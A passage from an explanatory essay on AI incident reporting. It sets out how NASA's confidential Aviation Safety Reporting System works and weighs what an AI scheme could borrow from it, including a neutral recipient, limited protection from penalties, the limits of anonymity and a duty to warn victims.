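Whether a company keeps its promises also depends on the people in it. An engineer may insist on telling the victim because it is the right thing to do, while an executive may expect to have left before anyone finds out. And a company that conceals several incidents risks investigators uncovering all of them when they look into one.

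### Confidential reporting in aviation

Since 1976, NASA, the US space agency, has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about the hazards it finds.

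In return, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if it learns of the violation some other way, provided that the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. In the model, the scheme keeps C low and reduces what pilots stand to lose from exposure, but only if they report.

An AI scheme could copy the neutral recipient and the limited protection from penalties. The recipient could also warn other developers about problems such as the faulty test environment at Irregular.

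Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess whose model a report described. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while a developer's report would probably go through its lawyers and executives first. Letting individual engineers report would be closer to the aviation scheme, if the law protected them from dismissal.

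Confidential reporting in aviation also supplements compulsory rules. Aircraft operators must notify the government of accidents immediately, and independent investigators look into them. AI developers have far fewer such duties, so a purely voluntary scheme would leave them to decide whether to report even the worst cases.

An AI scheme could keep the developer's name from the public, but it would also have to require the developer to warn the victim. Pilots can often learn from a near miss without knowing who was involved, but an anonymised warning would not help the haulage firm.
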